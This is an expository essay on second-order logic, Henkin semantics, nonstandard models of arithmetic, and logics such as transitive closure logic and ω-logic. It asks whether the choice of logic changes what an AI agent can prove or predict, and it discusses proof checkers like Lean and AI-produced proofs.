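If the hypothesis is either true or false, then exactly one of these sentences has a full model, and the negation of the other is valid. In that sense full semantics settles the hypothesis, as Georg Kreisel pointed out in 1967 about second-order set theory. But it provides no way to find out which sentence has the model. The usual second-order rules prove neither negation, since ZFC can reproduce any proof they allow. Some logicians doubt that the hypothesis has a truth value. If they are right, "all subsets" is not definite enough to make every second-order sentence true or false, and an engineer who stipulates full semantics for an agent has not fully fixed what the agent's sentences mean.

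### Henkin semantics

In 1950 Leon Henkin found a reading of second-order logic for which the usual rules are complete. Under Henkin semantics, an interpretation supplies a domain and a collection G of subsets of the domain and relations on it. "Every X" then ranges over G, which may leave some subsets out. G must make the comprehension and choice axioms true. If G contained only the empty set and {0}, for example, comprehension would fail for "x is even". It isn't enough for G to contain every set that a first-order formula defines, because the formulas in comprehension axioms can also quantify over sets. An interpretation that meets the requirement is a Henkin model, and a full model is a Henkin model in which G contains every subset of the domain and every relation on it.

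Henkin's theorem is that the rules derive a sentence if and only if it is true in all Henkin models. One way to see why is to translate second-order logic into first-order logic with two sorts of objects, "numbers" and "sets":

1. Replace the formula X(y) with y E X, where E is an ordinary relation symbol that stands for membership. "Every X" becomes a first-order quantifier over the second sort of object.

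2. Turn each comprehension axiom into a first-order axiom about E. For "x is even", the axiom is that some set has exactly the even numbers as members. Add an axiom that two sets with the same members are identical.

3. Given any model of the resulting first-order theory, replace each object of the second sort with the collection of numbers that bear E to it. The result is a Henkin model, and the same sentences are true in it.

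Relations generally need further sorts, but in arithmetic a single number can encode a pair, so sets of numbers can represent relations. First-order logic is complete, so a sentence that is true in all Henkin models has a first-order proof, which the translation turns back into a second-order proof. The predicates "is a number" and "is a set" can even replace the separate sorts. Second-order logic with Henkin semantics therefore differs from a first-order theory of numbers and sets mostly in notation.

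Compactness holds here because it holds for first-order logic, so there are nonstandard models again. The argument that gave PA a model with a nonstandard number c also gives the second-order axioms a Henkin model with one. The induction axiom is true in this model only because G does not contain the set of ordinary numbers. Since c is not in that set, the axiom would be false if G contained it.

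An agent cannot exclude these models by adding an axiom that no sets are missing, because no second-order sentence is true in exactly the full models. For example, "for every X there is a Y with the same members" is true whatever sets G leaves out, since both quantifiers range over G.

The usual rules of second-order logic are enough to prove a version of Dedekind's theorem, that any two structures that satisfy the axioms are copies of one another. The relation R and the set X in the proof can both be defined in second-order logic, so the comprehension axioms guarantee that they exist. Jouko Väänänen, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on second-order logic, calls this result internal categoricity. The proof is valid in every Henkin model, including the one with c. Any two structures in that model that satisfy the axioms are still copies of one another, but both contain nonstandard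 numbers. An agent could therefore prove that there is only one structure of natural numbers, and everything it can prove would still be true in a model where that structure is nonstandard.

### Can the choice matter to an AI?

From these results one can argue that second-order logic offers an AI nothing that first-order logic does not:

1. An AI is a program, so if it reasons by proof, an algorithm can check its proofs.
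2. Any system with such a checker has a list of theorems that a machine can produce, by going through all strings of symbols and keeping those that pass as proofs.
3. No such list contains all the consequences of the second-order axioms under full semantics and nothing else. If the AI's rules are sound, they therefore miss some consequences.
4. The theorems on the list are also the theorems of a first-order theory with several sorts, and that theory has nonstandard models. So nothing the AI can prove rules those models out.
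5. The claimed benefit of second-order logic was that it rules them out.
6. What an AI does depends on what it can derive, so the choice between the two logics makes no difference to it.

People sometimes overstate the third premise. Second-order logic can have automated proof checkers, but only for rules that leave out some consequences. In a LessWrong discussion of Landsburg's post, *Steven Landsburg "Accounting for Numbers"*, one commenter first wrote that it can have none, then made this correction, and another pointed to Coq as evidence that such checkers are useful. The fourth premise also applies beyond the rules of Hilbert and Ackermann. Whatever checkable rules an engineer adds, a machine can list the theorems, and William Craig showed that any theory with such a list has axioms that a machine can recognise.

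The argument shows that full semantics adds nothing to what an agent can deduce. Two agents with the same rules derive the same sentences, even if their designers intend full semantics for one and Henkin semantics for the other. The second-order rules still have an advantage over PA, because an agent can use them to prove Con(PA), which it could not prove in PA alone. This advantage comes from the comprehension axioms, which the first-order theory of numbers and sets also has.

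A defender of second-order logic can reply that a language may express claims that its user cannot exploit in inference. Mathematicians understood Fermat's last theorem for centuries before anyone could prove it. Similarly, an agent might use "every X" to mean *all* sets, although its proofs would be the same if it meant fewer. Its belief that a program halts would then be false if the program runs for ever, and a halting step at a nonstandard number could not make it true. This would matter to a designer who wants to know whether the agent's beliefs are true, or who writes a goal for it in second-order logic.

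This reply succeeds against the fifth premise but not the sixth. Ruling out nonstandard models could benefit the agent by fixing what its sentences mean, and the argument concerns only what it can prove. But if the agent acts only on what it derives, the extra meaning does not affect its actions. The reply must also explain why "every X" has its full meaning in the agent's language, since neither the rules nor any further axiom can supply that meaning. An engineer can write "full semantics" in the documentation, but this raises the same question about the engineer's words.

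### Set theory in disguise?

W. V. Quine called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing" in 1970. Explaining what "every X" ranges over requires talking about all the subsets of a domain, and which subsets exist is a question for set theory. Landsburg makes the same objection to Yudkowsky's account of numbers. Proving that the second-order axioms have only one model requires substantial set theory, so the account explains numbers by taking sets for granted. Landsburg sees no advantage in this, since people studied numbers formally for millennia before they studied sets. He prefers to say that numbers are simply "out there" and open to intuition.

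Landsburg also argues that any account of numbers through logic is circular, because understanding what a proof is requires understanding the idea of a sequence of steps, and with it a good deal about numbers. This objection applies to first-order logic as much as to second-order logic. First-order formulas and proofs are finite strings, so someone who did not know what "finite" meant could not tell which strings were proofs.

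Väänänen makes precise how truth in full second-order logic depends on the background sets. Cohen's method yields two countable models of any chosen finite part of ZFC, one inside the other, such that the continuum hypothesis is true in the smaller and false in the larger. The second-order sentence for the hypothesis therefore has a model if the smaller is taken to be the whole universe of sets, but none if the larger is. The truth of a first-order sentence in a given structure does not vary between models like these. Väänänen also proved that no structure that second-order logic can characterise is rich enough to define second-order validity, and concludes that some reference to set theory seems inevitable in understanding it.

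Second-order logic clearly differs from set theory, however, in how much it proves to exist. Set theory proves that there are infinitely many things, and infinite sets of ever larger sizes. The axioms of second-order logic are true in a domain with a single object, so they do not prove that there are two. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes this to undermine Quine's description. The difference answers the charge that second-order logic tacitly assumes a vast universe of sets, but not the charge that nobody can explain its quantifiers without one.

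Stewart Shapiro (1991) recommends explaining second-order quantifiers in second-order terms, with second-order set theory as the background theory. Critics can then ask what that theory's quantifiers mean, and so on without end. Väänänen prefers first-order set theory as the background partly because first-order truth is stable between models of set theory, so there is less need to keep asking. But this stability holds only between transitive models, whose natural numbers are the ordinary ones. First-order set theory also has models with nonstandard numbers, and which sentences have proofs can vary between these models. So critics of full second-order semantics also rely on an understanding of "finite" that no first-order axioms capture.

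In 1984 George Boolos proposed avoiding sets altogether by reading "there is a set X" as a plural, "there are some things". Induction becomes the claim that if 0 is one of some numbers, and the successor of each of them is also one of them, then every number is one of them. People use such plurals without any set theory, as in "some critics admire only one another". Boolos reported a proof by David Kaplan that no first-order sentence is equivalent to this one. Kaplan gave "admire" an arithmetical meaning that turns the sentence into "there are some numbers, not including 0, such that the predecessor of each is also one of them". This is false of the ordinary numbers, because counting down from any of them ends at 0. It is true in every nonstandard model, where the nonstandard numbers fit the description. But some nonstandard models satisfy exactly the same first-order sentences as the standard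 model, so no first-order sentence is equivalent to Kaplan's.

The plural reading shows that people can state second-order claims without mentioning sets, but it is less clear whether it makes those claims definite. A sceptic can interpret "some numbers" so that it never picks out just the ordinary numbers of a nonstandard model, while all the usual rules for plurals remain valid. If an engineer gave an agent plural quantifiers, their rules would again fit both this interpretation and the intended one.

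One commenter in the LessWrong discussion gives a more modest defence, granting that second-order induction picks out the numbers only relative to the sets one already accepts. Suppose someone constructs a set P that contains 0, contains x + 1 whenever it contains x, and contains x only if there are twin primes (primes that differ by 2) greater than x. Anyone who accepts the construction, however abstract or unfamiliar the mathematics, must accept that there are infinitely many twin primes. Someone who replied that P contains only the "small" natural numbers would be using "natural number" wrongly.

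Another commenter correctly objects that first-order set theory allows the same inference, and that sentences such as the consistency of ZFC are still true in some models of set theory and false in others. But the example does show that PA's schema leaves out a commitment to induction for sets that one has not yet learned to describe. A programmer could give a first-order agent much the same commitment by instructing it to extend the schema whenever its vocabulary grows. The agent would then reach new conclusions about numbers as it acquired new concepts, and a machine could still check each of its proofs.

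The objection about set theory is also weaker for the natural numbers than for the continuum hypothesis, which concerns all subsets of an infinite domain. To exclude a nonstandard model of arithmetic, it is enough to apply induction to one more set, the model's ordinary numbers. Someone who doubts that "all subsets" has a definite meaning may still think that "finitely many steps from 0" has one.

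## Logics between first-order and second-order, and the logics that AI provers use

An agent can exclude nonstandard numbers by stating that every number is finitely many steps from 0, which does not require quantifying over all sets. Several logics add little more than a notion of finiteness to first-order logic, and each can single out the ordinary numbers.

Dedekind faced the same problem when he chose his axioms. *The descriptive use of logic in mathematics* quotes a letter in which he explains that his simpler axioms also allowed "alien intruders" besides the numbers. He wanted to exclude them "without presupposing any arithmetic knowledge", so he defined a number as anything that belongs to every set containing the first number and the successor of each of its members. Logics weaker than second-order logic can also exclude the intruders, so the essay goes too far in concluding that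 this requires second-order vocabulary. But these weaker logics take "finite" as a basic notion, and Dedekind would probably have objected that this assumes the arithmetic he wanted to explain.

### Reaching every number from 0

Transitive closure logic adds one operator to first-order logic. The operator turns a formula φ(x, y) into a new formula φ*(s, t), which is true if s = t or if a finite chain leads from s to t, with φ true of each consecutive pair in the chain. If φ(x, y) means "y is a parent of x", then φ*(s, t) means "t is s or an ancestor of s".

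Cohen and Rowe (2018), in *Infinitary and Cyclic Proof Systems for Transitive Closure Logic*, use the operator to characterise the natural numbers. Let σ(x, y) be the formula Sx = y. The axiom is

∀x σ*(0, x),

which means that counting up from 0 reaches every number after finitely many steps. So everything in the domain is 0, S0, SS0 or some later object in this series. The two successor axioms ensure that no two of these are the same, so the domain is a copy of the ordinary numbers. The loop A, B, C cannot be in it, and neither can a nonstandard number, because no finite chain leads to them from 0.

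This logic therefore has no compactness theorem. PA was given a nonstandard model by adding the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite number of these have a model together with the axiom above. All of them together with that axiom have none, because it requires c to be some finite number n of steps from 0, which would make c > n false.

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no system of finite, checkable proofs derives everything that is true on this reading. The usual system has three rules for the operator:

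- Everything reaches itself.
- If s reaches r, and φ(r, t) is true, then s reaches t.
- If a property always passes from x to y when φ(x, y) is true, it passes from s to everything that s reaches.

These rules are complete for a Henkin semantics, in which "s reaches t" means only that t belongs to every *available* set that contains s and is closed under φ. This reading allows nonstandard numbers again. With the axioms of arithmetic added, the rules prove exactly what PA proves, because PA can encode a finite chain as a single number and so translate every use of the operator. An agent that moved from PA to this system would gain a sentence that singles out the ordinary numbers, but no new theorems about them.

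Cohen and Rowe also give a system with infinite proofs that is complete for the intended reading. It replaces the induction rule with a division into cases: if s reaches t, then either t is s, or s reaches some z that is one step before t. The same division applies to z, so some branches of a proof may never end. The system accepts such a proof only if every endless branch, from some point on, follows one chain and steps back along it infinitely often. A real chain is finite, so no counterexample could persist all the way along such a branch. Some of these infinite proofs repeat themselves, so a computer can check them as finite diagrams with loops. But with the axioms of arithmetic, the repeating proofs again yield only PA's theorems.

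### Quantifying over finite sets

Weak second-order logic has variables for sets, but they range only over *finite* sets. An agent could add this axiom to PA:

∀x ∃X [X(x) ∧ ∀y (X(Sy) → X(y))].

It means that every number x belongs to a finite set that contains the predecessor of each of its nonzero members. For an ordinary number n, {0, 1, …, n} is such a set. Any such set containing a nonstandard number c would also contain c − 1, c − 2 and so on without end, so it would not be finite.

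*Rich groups, weak second order logic, and applications* (2021) shows that weak second-order logic is equivalent to part of an infinitary logic, in which a sentence can contain infinitely many clauses joined by "and" or "or". The infinitary sentence "every x is 0, or S0, or SS0, or …" rules out nonstandard numbers directly. An agent cannot store an infinitely long sentence, but it can rule out nonstandard numbers with a finite sentence of weak second-order logic.

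First-order logic can also represent finite sets. *Projective curves and weak second-order logic* (2025) does this by adding a second sort of object to a structure, with one object for each finite set. But first-order axioms cannot guarantee that these objects correspond only to finite sets. In a nonstandard model, one of them may stand for the set of all numbers up to a nonstandard number c, which is infinite but satisfies every first-order condition that the finite sets satisfy. Henkin models of second-order arithmetic contain nonstandard numbers because they leave out a set, whereas these models contain extra "finite" sets.

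Adding only finiteness to first-order logic avoids the problem that full second-order logic has with the continuum hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that whether a set is infinite does not vary between transitive models of set theory, so the truth of a sentence containing "there are infinitely many" is as stable between those models as that of a first-order sentence.

### A rule with infinitely many premises

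ω-logic changes the rules of inference instead of the vocabulary. Its extra rule, the ω-rule, has one premise for each ordinary number:

from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), …, infer ∀x φ(x).

If a program never halts, PA proves ¬H(0), ¬H(1) and so on, and the ω-rule then gives ∀t ¬H(t). PA with this rule proves every arithmetical truth, which can be shown by induction on the complexity of sentences. If ∀x φ(x) is true, so are all its instances. These are simpler sentences, so by the induction hypothesis they are provable, and the ω-rule then gives ∀x φ(x).

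The usual ω-rule lets an agent prove every true sentence of arithmetic, but it does not exclude nonstandard models. Baldwin and Brîncuş (2026) point out in *Categoricity for an inferential ω-logic and in Lω₁,ω* that the models of PA with this rule are exactly the models of true arithmetic, some of which contain nonstandard numbers. Transitive closure logic excludes all the unintended models but gives no new theorems.

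Baldwin and Brîncuş strengthen the rule by letting φ contain names for any further objects in the domain. Suppose a model contains an object d that is not an ordinary number. Then 0 ≠ d, 1 ≠ d, 2 ≠ d and so on are true. The stronger rule gives ∀x (x ≠ d), which implies d ≠ d, a contradiction. So no such model obeys the stronger rule. The argument doesn't use induction, and it works even for Robinson's Q, a theory much weaker than PA.

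However, the argument works only if the premises cover the ordinary numbers and nothing else. If "one premise for each number" also covered d, the premises would include the false statement d ≠ d, and the rule would not apply. The stronger rule excludes nonstandard numbers only for someone who already has a definite idea of the series 0, 1, 2 and so on.

An agent also cannot check infinitely many premises one at a time. It could instead accept a program that produces a proof of φ(n) for any given n. Joseph Shoenfield showed in 1959 that every arithmetical truth has an infinite proof that a program can generate. But the agent would have to know that the program succeeds for every n, which is another claim about all numbers, and no algorithm can decide all such claims.

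### Lindström's theorem

First-order logic is compact and has the downward Löwenheim–Skolem property, which means that any sentence with an infinite model has a countable one. In 1969 Per Lindström proved that any logic that can express everything first-order logic can, and more, lacks at least one of these properties. The theorem applies to logics that meet some mild conditions, such as having "not" and "and" and making the same sentences true in structures that are copies of each other.

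The proof shows why finiteness is hard to avoid. Suppose a logic has the downward property and contains a sentence ψ that is not equivalent to any first-order sentence.

1. For every n there are two structures, one where ψ is true and one where it is false, that no first-order sentence with at most n nested quantifiers can tell apart. This means that one can match objects in the two structures back and forth for n rounds without a mismatch.

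2. The logic can describe this whole situation in one sentence, which covers both structures, the matching and an ordered list of the rounds.

3. If the list of rounds could be infinite, the downward property would provide a countable example. But countable structures that can be matched for ever are copies of each other, so ψ could not be true in one and false in the other.

4. So the sentence in step 2 has models with any finite number of rounds, but none with infinitely many. Adding "there are at least 2 rounds", "there are at least 3 rounds" and so on then violates compactness.

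If a designer gives an agent a logic stronger than first-order logic that keeps the downward property, that logic can therefore express finiteness in some form. Avoiding this requires giving up the downward property. For example, adding the quantifier "there are uncountably many" to first-order logic gives a stronger logic that still has a complete proof procedure. This logic is also compact for countable sets of sentences, so adding the name c and its axioms to arithmetic still produces a nonstandard model. A logic that singles out the natural numbers can't be compact, because compactness would guarantee a model of the axioms about c, and that model would be nonstandard.

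### Restricting attention to finite domains

An agent might try to avoid these problems by assuming that its world is finite. As with the 256 moments, a first-order sentence can completely describe each finite structure with finitely many relations by listing its objects, adding that there are no others, and specifying which relations hold between them. An agent that does not know the size of its world could instead ask which sentences are true in all finite structures.

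Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no proof procedure derives exactly the first-order sentences true in all finite structures. For any program, one can write a first-order sentence that describes a complete run ending in a halt, with objects in the domain serving as time steps and memory locations. That sentence has a finite model if and only if the program halts, so its negation is true in all finite structures if and only if the program never halts. If a proof procedure derived exactly the sentences true in all finite structures, one could run any program while searching for a proof of the negation. Either the program would halt or the proof would turn up, which would solve the halting problem, and no algorithm can do that.

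However, a machine can find every sentence that is false in some finite structure by going through the finite structures one at a time. In ordinary first-order logic the reverse is true, since a machine can list the sentences that are true in all structures but not those that are false in some structure.

The table compares the main candidates. Its entries for ω-logic cover only models in which every number is one of 0, S0, SS0 and so on.

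| Logic | Singles out the natural numbers? | Compact? | Downward Löwenheim–Skolem? | Complete proof procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First-order, finite domains only | No, it has no infinite models | No | Trivially | No |
| First-order with "there are uncountably many" | No | For countable sets of sentences | No | Yes |
| ω-logic | Yes | No | Yes | Only with infinite proofs |
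| Weak second-order | Yes | No | Yes | Only with infinite proofs |
| Transitive closure | Yes | No | Yes | Only with infinite proofs |
| Second-order, full semantics | Yes | No | No | No |
| Second-order, Henkin semantics | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### HOL and Lean

People who check mathematics by computer mostly use higher-order languages. One of these is simple type theory, which Alonzo Church published in 1940 and in which every expression has a type. The basic types are individuals and truth values, and for any types A and B there is a type A → B of functions from A to B. A property of numbers is a function from numbers to truth values, a property of such properties is a function from those functions to truth values, and so on. Proof checkers such as HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL use versions of this logic, known as HOL. Thomas Hales's team used both to check his proof of the Kepler conjecture,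 which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Researchers have also used HOL to model agents that reason about modified versions of themselves.

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, uses dependent type theory, in which a type can depend on a value. For example, lists of length n have a separate type for each number n. Propositions are also types, and a proof of a proposition is an object of that type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A small program called the kernel checks a proof by confirming that it has the right type.

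A user defines the natural numbers in Lean by declaring that 0 is a number and that S n is a number whenever n is. Lean generates an induction principle that covers every predicate of type ℕ → Prop, where Prop is the type of propositions. This principle has the same form as the second-order induction axiom. Lean's theory is far stronger than PA and can prove the consistency of both PA and ZFC.

AI systems now produce many proofs in Lean. Scott Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (2026) that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine problems posed by Paul Erdős and wrote all its proofs in Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI released proofs of many more open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems. Aaronson notes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that this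 proof has a Lean version. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the release contained 722 manuscripts, and that the three OpenAI later withdrew came from a group without Lean proofs.

Lean's kernel checks that a statement follows from the axioms, but it can't check whether the statement expresses the intended problem, so people have to judge that. They disagree about it in the case of OpenAI's announced proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well founded. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists compared the Lean version with the problem and were satisfied, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official problem explicitly excludes the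 weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved.

### Why Lean still has unintended models

Suppose a user declares a new constant c of type ℕ in Lean and adds the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. If Lean's rules are consistent, these axioms don't lead to a contradiction, because any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them.

There are also models that contain such a c. Henkin's 1950 completeness theorem covers simple type theory, so it provides one for HOL. For Lean, one can interpret types as sets inside a model of a suitably strong set theory whose "natural numbers" include nonstandard ones. Every theorem of Lean is true under this interpretation. The induction principle is true because no C of type ℕ → Prop picks out just the ordinary numbers. Lean can also prove Dedekind's theorem, but as in Henkin models, this does not exclude nonstandard numbers. These facts are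 about Lean's language, and the network that wrote a proof may have a different internal language or none.

A sentence that Lean has proved is true in every model of Lean's theory, including the unintended ones. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon confirmed the proof in Lean and shortened it to 300,000 lines, or 76,000 with extreme compression. The hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, so the proof shows that a search for a counterexample never halts. No model of Lean's theory contains a counterexample, even at a nonstandard number. If PA cannot prove the hypothesis, however, some nonstandard model of PA does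 contain one. Lean also cannot prove that its own rules are consistent, if they are, so in some models of its theory a search for a contradiction in those rules halts at a nonstandard step, as with PA.

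## Whether the choice of logic changes what an agent predicts

Suppose a machine lists the proofs in PA in order of length and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Assume that PA is consistent, so the machine runs for ever. ZFC can prove that the machine never halts, but PA cannot. So an agent's logic seems to affect what the agent should expect to see when watching the machine.

### Dated and undated predictions

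The claim that this machine, the PA searcher, has not halted by step 1,000 is a dated prediction. A proof in PA can settle this by tracing the 1,000 steps, and the same is true for any other ordinary number of steps. Whatever PA proves is true in all its models, so every dated prediction has the same truth value in every model of PA as in the standard one. If the searcher halts in some model, it halts after every ordinary step.

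The models differ only on the undated claim that the searcher never halts. An agent could believe PA and the false sentence ¬Con(PA), and so expect the searcher to halt, but it would still get every dated prediction right because it accepts all of PA's theorems.

The table also includes a second machine, the ZFC searcher, which looks for a contradiction in ZFC in the same way. The table is based on the assumption that ZFC is consistent and proves no false claims about halting.

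| What the agent accepts | Has either machine halted by step n? | Does the PA searcher ever halt? | Does the ZFC searcher ever halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Proves "no" for each n | Proves neither answer | Proves neither answer |
| PA + ¬Con(PA) | Proves "no" for each n | Proves "yes", wrongly | Proves "yes", wrongly |
| PA + Con(PA) | Proves "no" for each n | Proves "no" | Proves neither answer |
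| Arithmetic with the usual second-order rules | Proves "no" for each n | Proves "no" | Proves neither answer |
| ZFC | Proves "no" for each n | Proves "no" | Proves neither answer |
| ZFC + Con(ZFC) | Proves "no" for each n | Proves "no" | Proves "no" |

The second row has two wrong answers because ZFC proves everything PA proves, so a contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in ZFC.

One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue *Second-Order Logic* expected somebody to object that "this machine never halts" is not a prediction, because nobody can watch a machine forever. Another reader answered that the claim is shorthand for infinitely many testable predictions, that the machine does not halt after one step, after two steps, and so on. If the claim is false, one of these predictions will fail. A third reader thought "this machine halts" was more troublesome, because it sets no time by which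 the machine must halt, so no amount of waiting can refute it.

A belief that a machine will eventually halt can affect what an agent does even if the belief gives no date. Suppose someone offers a prize, payable when the PA searcher halts, for a small fee now. An agent that believes ¬Con(PA) might pay the fee because it expects the machine to halt. But if it values the offer one date at a time, it will value the prize at nothing for every date, because it can prove for each one that the machine will still be running. Whether the false belief costs the agent money therefore depends on which calculation it uses. One remedy is a prior in which the probability that the machine ever halts equals the sum of the probabilities that it halts at each particular step.

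### How long an agent would have to watch

For a machine of known size, the undated claim is equivalent to a single dated one. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of instructions, and its size is the number of states in the table. Let BB(n) be the largest number of steps taken by any two-symbol, n-state machine that halts when started on a blank tape. BB(5) is 47,176,870, so a two-symbol, five-state machine that starts on a blank tape and is still running after that many steps will never halt. But no program can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem.

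The ZFC searcher can be quite small. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a machine with 215 states, and therefore a table of 430 entries, that halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. ZF and ZFC prove that exactly the same machines run for ever, so neither can settle whether this one halts. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) presented the first explicit machine of this kind, with 7,910 states, in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*. The record stood at 432 states from August 2025 until October 2026, when people working with AI systems reduced it to 215 in under two weeks. They checked the last three machines in Rocq, the proof checker formerly called Coq. Such a machine must have at least six states, because mathematicians have settled all five-state machines by methods that ZF can reproduce.

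If ZFC is consistent and sound, it therefore cannot prove what BB(215) is. Someone who knew the value could add it to PA as an axiom and derive the consistency of ZFC, because the extended theory proves that the machine is still running after that many steps and so never halts. BusyBeaverWiki credits the general form of this observation to Oscar Cunningham. In a model where the machine halts at a nonstandard step, BB(215) is a nonstandard number.

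Some much smaller machines also behave in ways that nobody has worked out. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how a system built on Google's Gemini model studied eleven six-state machines. The system found arithmetical rules that summarise many steps of each machine at once, and proved them in Lean. The rules resemble the Collatz problem, the question of whether repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. In October 2026 it was still unknown whether any of the eleven halts, but this is not evidence that ZFC cannot settle the question.

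### Short proofs about distant dates

PA proves or refutes every dated prediction, but the proof may be too long to be useful. For example, let D(n) be the claim that the PA searcher finds no contradiction among proofs of at most n symbols. D(n) is a dated prediction because the searcher finishes checking those proofs at a definite step.

ZFC proves D(n) for all n at once, so an agent can get the claim for a particular n by substituting that number, which adds about log n symbols, roughly the length of n in binary. The shortest proof in PA is much longer. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that it has at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε > 0, according to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016). Pudlák raised this bound to about n/(log n)² for proofs in which any object shown to exist can be given a name. For n = 10^100, that is around 10^95 symbols, ignoring constant factors,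 while n has only 333 binary digits.

The proof of the lower bound follows Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but keeps track of lengths:

1. Construct a sentence δ(n) that means "δ(n) has no proof in PA of at most n symbols".

2. Suppose it had such a proof. PA could then verify that this proof exists, in a number of symbols that is polynomial in n (at most some fixed power of n, roughly). That would refute δ(n), so PA would be inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, δ(n) is true and all its proofs are longer than n.

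3. PA can carry out the reasoning in step 2 for itself, briefly. If no contradiction has a proof of at most m symbols, where m is a suitable power of n, then δ(n) is true. So PA has a short derivation of δ(n) from D(m).

4. A very short proof of D(m) would therefore give a proof of δ(n) with fewer than n symbols, which step 2 rules out.

*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains how Gödel's theorem then follows from the bound. If PA proved the single statement that D(n) holds for all n, substitution would give each instance a proof of about log n symbols, which for large n is shorter than the bound allows.

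A proof of D(n) in PA can still be much shorter than the machine's run. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so checking them all would take something like 2^n steps. Pudlák showed that PA proves D(n) in a number of symbols polynomial in n, using a formula that defines truth for sentences of limited complexity. An agent that reasons in PA can therefore predict the searcher well ahead of time, but not nearly as far ahead as one that reasons in ZFC.

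Gödel announced a more general result in 1936. PA is first-order arithmetic, second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. Each higher theory proves some theorems of the one below it in so many fewer lines that no computable function of the shorter proof's length bounds the length of the longer one. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, notes that Gödel never published a proof. In 1952 Andrzej Mostowski proved the version that measures length in symbols. The version that counts lines, for arithmetic with ordinary addition and multiplication, had no publicly known proof until Buss (1994) gave one in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*. Buss proved a stronger result, that there are Π1 sentences, all provable in the lower theory, that the higher theory proves within some fixed number of lines, although no fixed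 number is enough for all of them in the lower theory.

Friedman found a more natural example, about trees (branching diagrams). A program searches for a number n such that, in any list of n trees whose kth tree has at most k + 10 nodes, some tree fits inside a later one. The program halts. PA can prove this, as it can for every program that halts, but its shortest proof has more symbols than a tower of about a thousand 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). Second-order arithmetic has a short proof that the program halts.

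The shorter proofs come from the comprehension axioms, so none of this depends on full semantics. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008) describes a first-order system with built-in rules for computation that efficiently simulates higher-order arithmetic.

The agent also has to trust the stronger theory. Pudlák points out that a consistency proof is useless if one has no reason to think the theory that proves it is consistent. An inconsistent theory would also prove D(10^100) in a few lines, along with its negation. So an agent that moves from PA to ZFC saves time by relying on more assumptions, and how much it should rely on them depends on its evidence for them.

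The difference between ordinary and nonstandard numbers stops mattering in practice when the proofs that would reveal it are too long to construct. Pudlák's chapter *The Lengths of Proofs* describes an idea, going back to Rohit Parikh in 1971, of adding a new property I to the true sentences of arithmetic. The property has three axioms: 0 has I, x + 1 has I whenever x does, and a tower of 2^100 twos does not have I. Induction does not apply to I. The axioms contradict each other, since one can count up from 0 to the tower, but any derivation of the contradiction would be too long to construct. An agent with these axioms would treat the tower, an ordinary number, as lying beyond everything it can count to, as a nonstandard number does, and would never derive the contradiction.

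### The argument from physical time

*Second-Order Logic* gives the fullest argument that the choice of logic should matter to an AI. It is a dialogue between two unnamed speakers, a defender of second-order logic and a sceptic who doubts that it adds anything. The defender first argues that only second-order logic justifies expecting the PA searcher to keep running. The sceptic replies that first-order set theory justifies the same expectation.

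The defender then asks why physical time should leave out exactly the nonstandard moments that set theory rules out. If someone built a machine to search for contradictions in set theory, the sceptic would need a stronger theory to predict that it never halts, and a still stronger one for a machine that searched for contradictions in that theory. The defender argues that someone who is always willing to adopt a stronger theory has assumed from the start that time contains only standard moments.

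That seems a fair account of how people think about such machines, but an agent does not need second-order logic to imitate it. An engineer could give the agent a rule that whenever it accepts a theory T, it also accepts Con(T). The agent would then predict "never halts" for each machine that searches for a contradiction in a theory it accepts, and every sentence involved is first-order. The rule also exposes some mistakes. If the agent accepts PA + ¬Con(PA), it must also accept that this theory is consistent. This implies that PA is consistent, which contradicts the ¬Con(PA) it already accepted.

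The defender also claims to be able to tell standard from nonstandard times, since a search for a contradiction in PA could succeed only at a nonstandard time. But an agent could never observe such a success. Any halt it saw would come after a standard number of steps, and it should conclude that either PA is inconsistent or the hardware has failed. Hardware failure becomes more likely the longer the machine runs. One reader of the dialogue mentions cosmic rays, and another imagines that we live in a simulation whose operators break any machine that has spent a billion steps looking for contradictions in PA. Such possibilities affect what the agent sees late in a run much more than its logic does.

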